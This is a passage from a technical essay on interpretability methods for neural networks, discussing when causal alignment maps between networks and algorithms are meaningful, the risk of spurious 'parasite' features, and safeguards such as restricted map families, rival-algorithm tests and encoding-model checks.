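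Removing the plane used for the carry lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing random planes left it at 99.12 percent on average. The model's addition therefore hardly depends on this plane, although other parts of the network could have compensated for its removal. The model may still represent the carry in some other way.

### Which maps should count

Philosophers faced a version of this problem long before neural networks. An early proposal was that a physical system performs a computation if its states can be mapped to the states of a computational model so that the transitions match. Many philosophers concluded from a series of "triviality arguments" that this standard was too easy to meet. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the map to preserve the effects of interventions as well. The theorem of Sutter, Minder and colleagues shows that this is still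 not enough if the map φ is unrestricted.

Even a simple map can make it unclear which variables a system really has. Geiger and colleagues describe a second system that computes whether the first two digits are equal (D₁) and, separately, the final answer (D₂). It has no variable for whether the last two digits are equal, but comparing D₁ with D₂ recovers this information. For example, if D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, the last two digits must differ. An invertible map can therefore turn this system into the original algorithm with B₁ and B₂.

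Whether the second system implements the original algorithm depends on whether such maps should count. Geiger and colleagues connect this question to representation, starting from the view that an internal state represents something partly because of what causes it and what it causes. By this standard, the gender unit fails as a variable that controls the verb, because it has the right causes but affects the verb only through the map. Geiger and colleagues warn that permissive maps may lead to too many claims about representation, and argue that the question of whether such maps should count is best studied in connection with generalization and prediction.

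Sutter, Yao and colleagues relate their results to an earlier dispute about interventions. Makelov and coworkers had shown that a swap can work by activating a normally dormant pathway, much like the idle unit in the earlier replacement example. Wu and others replied that a genuine variable may also extend into directions that later layers ignore, so a swap that uses them is not necessarily misleading. Parasite features can be harder to detect because the direction that controls the output may be in regular use, as in the example, where a value of 1 in the number unit is normal for plural subjects.

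The alignment may also not be unique. Méloux and coworkers found that several algorithms can align with one network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. But even a unique alignment could be spurious, so ruling out other algorithms would not show that the network implements the one that fits.

### Safeguards from encoding models

An unrestricted encoding model is as uninformative as an unrestricted decoder. The earlier model with one feature per photograph fits its training data just as the map in the proof fits every swap. Researchers can apply much the same safeguards to alignment maps as to encoding models.

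Researchers can fix the map family in advance, so that they cannot keep adding complexity until IIA is high. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend using linear maps when there is reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise studying the trade-off between complexity and accuracy. Linear maps exclude lookup tables but not parasite features. Thobani and colleagues choose a map family by comparing similar systems, but this would not exclude parasite features either, because the kind of map that works well between two networks may still link unrelated features when used between a network and an algorithm.

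Sutter, Minder and colleagues also argue that generalization should play a central role. Researchers should hold out whatever the map could memorize, as in the test with new names. But a map that performs the computation itself can pass this test, and so can a parasite feature. In one experiment by Sutter, Yao and colleagues, a map made Llama's judgment of whether a review was positive depend on whether the review was about food or entertainment. On test sentences whose nouns and adjectives were all new, swaps still multiplied the odds of the intended judgment by 37.

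Both papers compare the result with cases where the map should fail. If a random network scores as well as the trained one under the same map family, the map is too flexible. Even if the random network scores poorly, the trained network's alignment could still be a parasite, because training may have created the directions that the parasite connects. Rival algorithms are a better test for parasites, as the maps that added 1 to 9 showed. The rivals must be algorithms that the network clearly does not implement, since two reasonable algorithms could both fit.

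A weight prior could also limit alignment maps, although neither paper tests one. For linear maps, the obvious choice is to penalize departures from a rotation, which would discourage maps that turn a small difference in gender into a large change in number. The penalty would not help when the classes are far enough apart for a rotation to connect the two features. Choosing its strength by IIA on held-out swaps would defeat its purpose, because parasite features score well on those swaps.

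An encoding model could test whether a swap produces the activations that the new value of the variable would normally produce. IIA does not test this because it measures only the output. In the example, a model fitted to singular and plural subjects of both genders would predict activations of (0.5, −1) for a singular feminine subject. The parasitic swap instead produces (0.5, 1), the activations for a plural feminine subject. Neither paper uses this test, though the comparison of where inputs lie in the plane is similar.

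A researcher could run the same check in terms of r and w by replacing w with the activation pattern that Haufe and colleagues derive from a decoder's weights, then seeing whether the swap still changes the output. This pattern shows how the activity normally changes with the decoded variable. For the gender direction r = (1, 0), it is (1, 0) if gender and number are unrelated in the data, while the parasitic map uses w = (1, 2). With the pattern in place of w, the verb would stay singular. The replacement resembles using an encoding model's predictions as activations, because the network's output isn't used to choose what to write.

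This test would also expose the map in the proof, which sends swapped coordinates to arbitrary unused activations. It could miss a parasite if gender and number were correlated in the data, because the activation pattern would then include part of the number direction. It could also wrongly reject a genuine variable if the encoding model described the activations poorly.

Gender and number can vary independently, so the researcher can observe every combination. The digits in a sum determine whether there is a carry, so the researcher cannot use an ordinary input to observe the activations for 27 + 64 without a carry. An encoding model would have to extrapolate from other sums, for instance by assuming that the carry and the digits have additive effects on the activations. If the swapped activations differed from the model's prediction, either the alignment map or this assumption could be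 wrong.
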